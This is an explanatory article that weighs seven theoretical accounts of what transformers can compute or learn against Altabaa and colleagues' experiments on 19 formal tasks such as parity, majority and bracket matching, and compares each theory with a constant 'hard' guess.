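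Yet the two theories contradict each other on parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones is odd or even. Parity is easy under the first theory and beyond the limit under the second. Finding out which theory is better requires applying both to the same tasks. Altabaa and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Lost in Transmission*, did this for seven theories and 19 tasks.

### Seven theories and three tests

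The theories differ mainly in how they model attention:

- The star-free theory assumes hard attention to a single earlier position per head. Such a model can follow the order of events in a string but cannot count in cycles, as parity requires.
- AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. It contains everything that hard attention can do, even when heads look both backwards and forwards.
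- TC⁰ adds gates that detect whether most of their inputs are ones. It contains everything that softmax attention can do with realistic precision.
- C-RASP is the programming language that Kraus and colleagues used, here in its basic form. It models attention as a uniform average, so positions can share only counts, such as the number of ones so far.
- MPC (massively parallel computation) treats positions as machines that exchange limited messages in each layer and can compute anything in between.
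- BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) is the theory from *Lost in Transmission*. A task is easy if, wherever one cuts the text, a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of attended tokens carry everything the second part needs from the first.
- The sensitivity theory comes from Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*. It keeps the softmax and concerns learnability. A task is hard if the number of digits that would each change the answer when flipped grows in proportion to the length of the input.

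The tasks include parity, majority (whether at least half the digits are ones), looking up the symbol at a given position, matching brackets, binary addition and finding paths in networks. For each theory and task, Altabaa and colleagues worked out whether the theory implies "easy" or "hard", proving new results where the literature had gaps. They then ran three tests:

1. They trained small four-layer transformers on inputs of one size, from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same size.
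2. They trained transformers on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, with five random starts each.
3. They gave five pretrained models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, a description of each task and three solved examples. Inputs went up to size 128, and reasoning was off.

For most tasks, they rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%. A task counts as easy if at least one model reaches 90% on this scale at the largest size. For parity, that means 95% accuracy. The table shows how often each theory's prediction matched the outcome.

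| Theory | Same size | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

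C-RASP did best of the six theories that cover all the tasks. BAPO's predictions matched only 8 of 17 outcomes for pretrained models, although it succeeded on the tasks in *Lost in Transmission*.

### The constant guess

The last row, which anyone can compute from the published outcomes, shows how often someone who knew nothing about transformers would have been right by always answering "hard." Small transformers failed on 11 of the 19 tasks and pretrained models on 15 of 17, so this guess is right on that many. C-RASP does better than the guess in both tests of small transformers. For pretrained models, every theory does worse than the guess. That includes the sensitivity theory, on whose seven tasks the guess is right six times. The tests of the single-head tipping formula had the same weakness, since always predicting immediate tipping did nearly as well as the formula.

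A theory differs from the constant guess of "hard" only where it predicts "easy", so it is more accurate than that guess if more than half of its "easy" predictions are correct. C-RASP made seven such predictions in each of the two tests of small transformers, and six were correct in the first test and five in the second. If each prediction had a 50% chance of being correct, the probability of doing at least this well would be 6% in the first test and 23% in the second. For pretrained models, one of C-RASP's five "easy" predictions was correct. TC⁰ and MPC each made 15 "easy" predictions, of which two were correct.

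The constant guess scored well in large part because of the choice of tasks. Altabaa and colleagues looked for tasks on which the theories disagree, which tend to be near the limit of what transformers can do. If they had included ten more tasks as simple as detecting a single 1 in a string, the guess would have done badly. The 15 failures therefore do not mean that chatbots fail at most things people ask of them.

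Averaging a theory's accuracy on the tasks that turned out easy with its accuracy on those that turned out hard reduces this dependence. Always answering "hard" then scores 50% for any mix of tasks. In the first test, C-RASP scores 83% and TC⁰ 59%. For pretrained models, AC⁰ and BAPO score highest, at 70%, and C-RASP falls to 62%. But only two tasks were easy for pretrained models, so each of those two determines a quarter of the score. The theories may have some predictive value for these models, but 17 tasks are too few to show it.

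The grading also hides large differences between failures. Small transformers matched brackets with unlimited nesting up to size 64 and failed at 256, but they never solved the three-look-up version of the induction task, even at size 8. Both tasks count as "hard". With a cut-off at 64, at least two more tasks would have counted as easy, and the constant guess would have scored 9 or less in the first test.

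### Right predictions with the wrong cause

Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP all correctly predict failure on parity. Their common explanation is that no single setting of the weights, in the kind of model they describe, works at every length. The training results point to a different cause. At length eight there are only 256 possible strings, and the largest training set had 65,536 examples, so each string appeared about 256 times. The transformers could have memorised the answers, but their accuracy on the training examples ended between 49.7% and 59.1% in the five runs, where guessing gives 50%.

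With the right weights, the model could solve the task at this length. A head can average the eight binary digits, which gives one of nine values, and an MLP can then label each value odd or even. Training did not find these weights, so the failure is one of learnability. Three theories of expressivity predicted the failure correctly but explained it incorrectly.

Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the sensitivity theory comes closest to the real cause. The average sensitivity of a task, written as_n for strings of length n, is the number of digits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings. For parity it is n, because every flip changes the answer. For majority it grows only with the square root of n, and for 101 digits it is about 8. Hahn and Rofin considered what happens to a transformer's output, which lies between −1 and 1, after a random change of size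 ρ to its weights. If S is the average squared change in the output, they proved that

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty} S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\text{as}_n}{2n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

for a network with L layers and vectors of d entries, where d is more than 12L. The last term shrinks exponentially as the vectors get longer. For parity the first term on the right is ½, and for majority it is zero. However small the change to the weights, it therefore disrupts parity on long enough strings. Weights that compute parity on such strings are isolated from one another, and a training procedure that moves in small steps is unlikely to find them.

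This is a better explanation than the other three, but it is also a limit theorem and does not predict failure at eight digits. Hahn and Rofin mention earlier studies in which transformers found solutions that worked on short strings but failed on longer ones. The failure at eight digits may therefore come partly from the training recipe, which used one learning rate and 2,048 steps for every task. Repeating the run with other settings would show how much the recipe contributed.

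A second example is edge existence, in which the model reads a list of links in a network and then has to determine whether a particular link is on it. C-RASP and the star-free theory predict failure, and small transformers did fail when the final answer was their only training signal. Altabaa and colleagues then moved the question to the front and labelled every link in the list as a match or not. With these changes, the same architecture solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. Both theories get credit for a correct prediction in the table, even though the architecture can do the task. The experiment changed the order and the labels together, so it does not show which change led to the improvement.

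### When small and large models disagree

Small transformers learned majority and position look-up at every size up to 256, while pretrained models had some success with short inputs but failed as the inputs grew. Small transformers failed at edge existence, which pretrained models solved without special training. Six of the 17 tasks in both tests had opposite outcomes for pretrained models and for small transformers on inputs of the training size. A theory makes at most one prediction per task, so any prediction it makes for these six must be wrong about one kind of model. The sensitivity theory covers only two of the six, majority and position look-up.

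A difference in architecture cannot explain these reversals if, as most researchers believe, the pretrained models are also transformers. But the two kinds of model learned from very different material. A small transformer was trained on up to 65,536 different examples of a single task, while a pretrained model was given three in its prompt and otherwise relied on earlier training done for other purposes. A theory of deployed models would need to account for that earlier training. The newest of the five models dates from March 2026, so the results may not apply to current models.

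Reasoning text changed the results far more than the choice of theory did. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to size 128, including parity and finding paths in networks. It still failed on brackets, binary addition, and one task that combines three look-ups. If the four bracket tasks and addition count as failures and the other twelve as successes, the constant guess drops from 15 correct answers to 5, and C-RASP from 12 to 4. All seven theories describe a single pass through the network, so this does not refute C-RASP. Hahn and Rofin note that parity solutions are no longer isolated when a model can write down intermediate steps.

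Some of the remaining failures may come from the test. On the bracket tasks, the model had to list every legal next symbol after each part of the string, which makes 257 lists for 128 pairs of brackets. A model that gets each list right 99.9% of the time would get all 257 right only 77% of the time, which counts as a failure. On addition, 3 to 25% of GPT-5's responses ran out of tokens, depending on the format. Excluding those responses would have raised its accuracy considerably at some sizes but not changed any grade.

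### What theorists can reply

Theorists can object that they never tried to predict how a product would perform. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that input length is not a parameter of the abstract transformer, which can process strings of any length. A theorem about this object classifies an architecture, which is a different task from predicting whether GPT-5 can find the majority among 128 digits in one pass.

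The objection is strongest for AC⁰ and TC⁰, which supply only upper limits. "Easy" here means only that the theorem doesn't rule the task out. TC⁰ rules out just the two path-finding tasks, assuming standard conjectures, and small transformers failed both. Its nine mistakes in the first test were all on tasks it doesn't rule out. Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were correct in that test, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they graded the abstract models regardless of what their inventors had proved.

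A theory of an architecture can also help in choosing one. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running memory. They doubled one term in the update rule so that a layer can reverse the sign of something in its memory. A layer that does this at every 1 in a string keeps track of parity, which is hard for ordinary attention to learn. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on the MMLU knowledge test with 49% fewer training tokens. On the RULER benchmark with texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9%, compared with 70.9% for Olmo 3 using the same method of extending the context.

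These gains are substantial, but they are weak evidence for the theory that motivated the design. MMLU does not require tracking parity, and Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear at first sight why greater expressivity on formal problems should help there, so they propose a further theory. The new layers also differ from attention in other ways, such as how they store old information.

The reply answers a complaint about a theorem's score in the table, but it doesn't help someone who cites the theorem to explain a chatbot's mistake, because that person is making a claim about a trained model. Kolaitis and Sengupta themselves call relating formal results to trained models a central challenge for the field.

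### Choosing tasks that separate the theories

Yuan and colleagues present circuit theories and communication theories as parts of a unified account of why transformers struggle with exact reasoning. These theories often contradict one another about the same tasks, and the tasks on which they disagree are the most useful for testing them.

A comparison should first set aside the tasks on which all the theories agree, which are seven of the 19. In the first test, every theory that applied to these seven was right, so they add the same points to every full score. On the other twelve, C-RASP was right nine times, the star-free theory eight times, and the constant guess nine times. All of C-RASP's advantage over the guess in that test therefore came from those seven tasks, which could not distinguish it from rival theories.

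C-RASP did better on longer inputs. On the nine disputed tasks in that test, it was right eight times, the guess six times, the star-free theory five times, and AC⁰, TC⁰, MPC and BAPO three times each. This fits earlier proofs that link C-RASP to length generalisation. But its lead over the guess depends on one task, brackets of a single type with unlimited nesting, on which only one of 135 trained models succeeded. If that model had failed, C-RASP and the guess would both have scored seven. The successful model's design also supports C-RASP. It had an added start token but no position encoding, and a C-RASP program solves this task by counting brackets with uniform attention, which needs no position encoding either.

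A good task for comparing rival theories also depends on one feature that they model differently. The majority task requires an attention head to combine information from the whole input, which hard attention cannot do. Small transformers learned the task and still succeeded on inputs eight times as long as the longest in training, which counts against the theories built on hard attention. For inputs of up to 256 digits, this result also counts against a statement by Yuan and colleagues that limited precision prevents transformers from representing majority.

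Looking something up by its content tests the opposite feature, which C-RASP lacks. Suppose a text lists L names, each with a yes or no, and then asks about one of them. C-RASP has to do its counting before it knows the question, so its counts must differ for every one of the 2^L possible lists. With s counts between 0 and L there are at most (L + 1)^s combinations, which gives

$$s \ge \frac{L}{\log_2(L+1)}$$

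For about a million names, that is at least 52,429 counts. A single softmax head can do the same task with vectors of 22 entries, because it can compare the question with each name. Altabaa and colleagues also proved a bound for transformers with uniform attention. Under this bound, a model with 36 layers and 16-bit numbers would need at least 810 value entries per layer to handle a million names. A layer of gpt-oss-120b has only 512, because its 64 heads share eight sets of values, so a model of that size could not do the task with uniform attention. In experiments with small models, forcing uniform attention also made performance much worse on many tasks.

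The experiment must also use the task that the proof covers. In the simplest induction task, the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and returns the symbol after it, so "b d a c b a" gives "c". C-RASP is the only theory that predicts failure here, but small transformers succeeded, and 5 of the 27 designs also succeeded on longer inputs. This does not clearly refute C-RASP, because the proof that it cannot do the task uses strings in which a symbol appears twice in a row, and the test inputs contained none. For two and three look-ups, the proof requires at least five and six different symbols respectively, and the tests used four. C-RASP may well fail on these restricted versions too, but that would need a separate proof.

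Two theories of learnability now make it possible to design such a test in advance. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, count the strings for which flipping any single digit leaves the answer unchanged. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many such strings once inputs are long enough, and conclude that tasks without any are unlearnable. Parity has none, so both theories explain why it is hard to learn, but their predictions differ for tasks that depend on only a few digits. A simpler explanation, that training struggles when no single digit helps predict the answer on its own, gives a third set of predictions.

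| Task | Average sensitivity | Strings no flip affects | Hahn and Rofin | Kövér and colleagues | No single-digit hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two hidden digits both ones? | 1 | A quarter | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Learnable |
| Is exactly one of two hidden digits a one? | 2 | None | Not ruled out | Unlearnable | Difficult |
| Is the first digit a one? | 1 | None | Not ruled out | Unlearnable | Learnable |

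Altabaa and colleagues tested tasks like the first two and graded both "easy". In their detailed results, small transformers learned the first kind efficiently, but on the second kind, at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each size from 64 upwards. That fits the last two columns. But the theorem by Kövér and colleagues cannot explain the failures at 64 digits, because for a model with four layers and vectors of 256 entries, the required number of unaffected strings is n^26.9, which exceeds the total number of strings until n reaches about 207.

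The third task separates the two remaining explanations. If the model used vectors of 64 entries instead of 256, the theorem could apply from about 10 digits, though it does not give the length at which it must apply. A researcher could train such a model on the first and third tasks at lengths from ten to several thousand digits. If the model learned the first task at every length but failed more often on the third as length increased, the count of unaffected strings would have predicted a result that average sensitivity and the simpler explanation did not.
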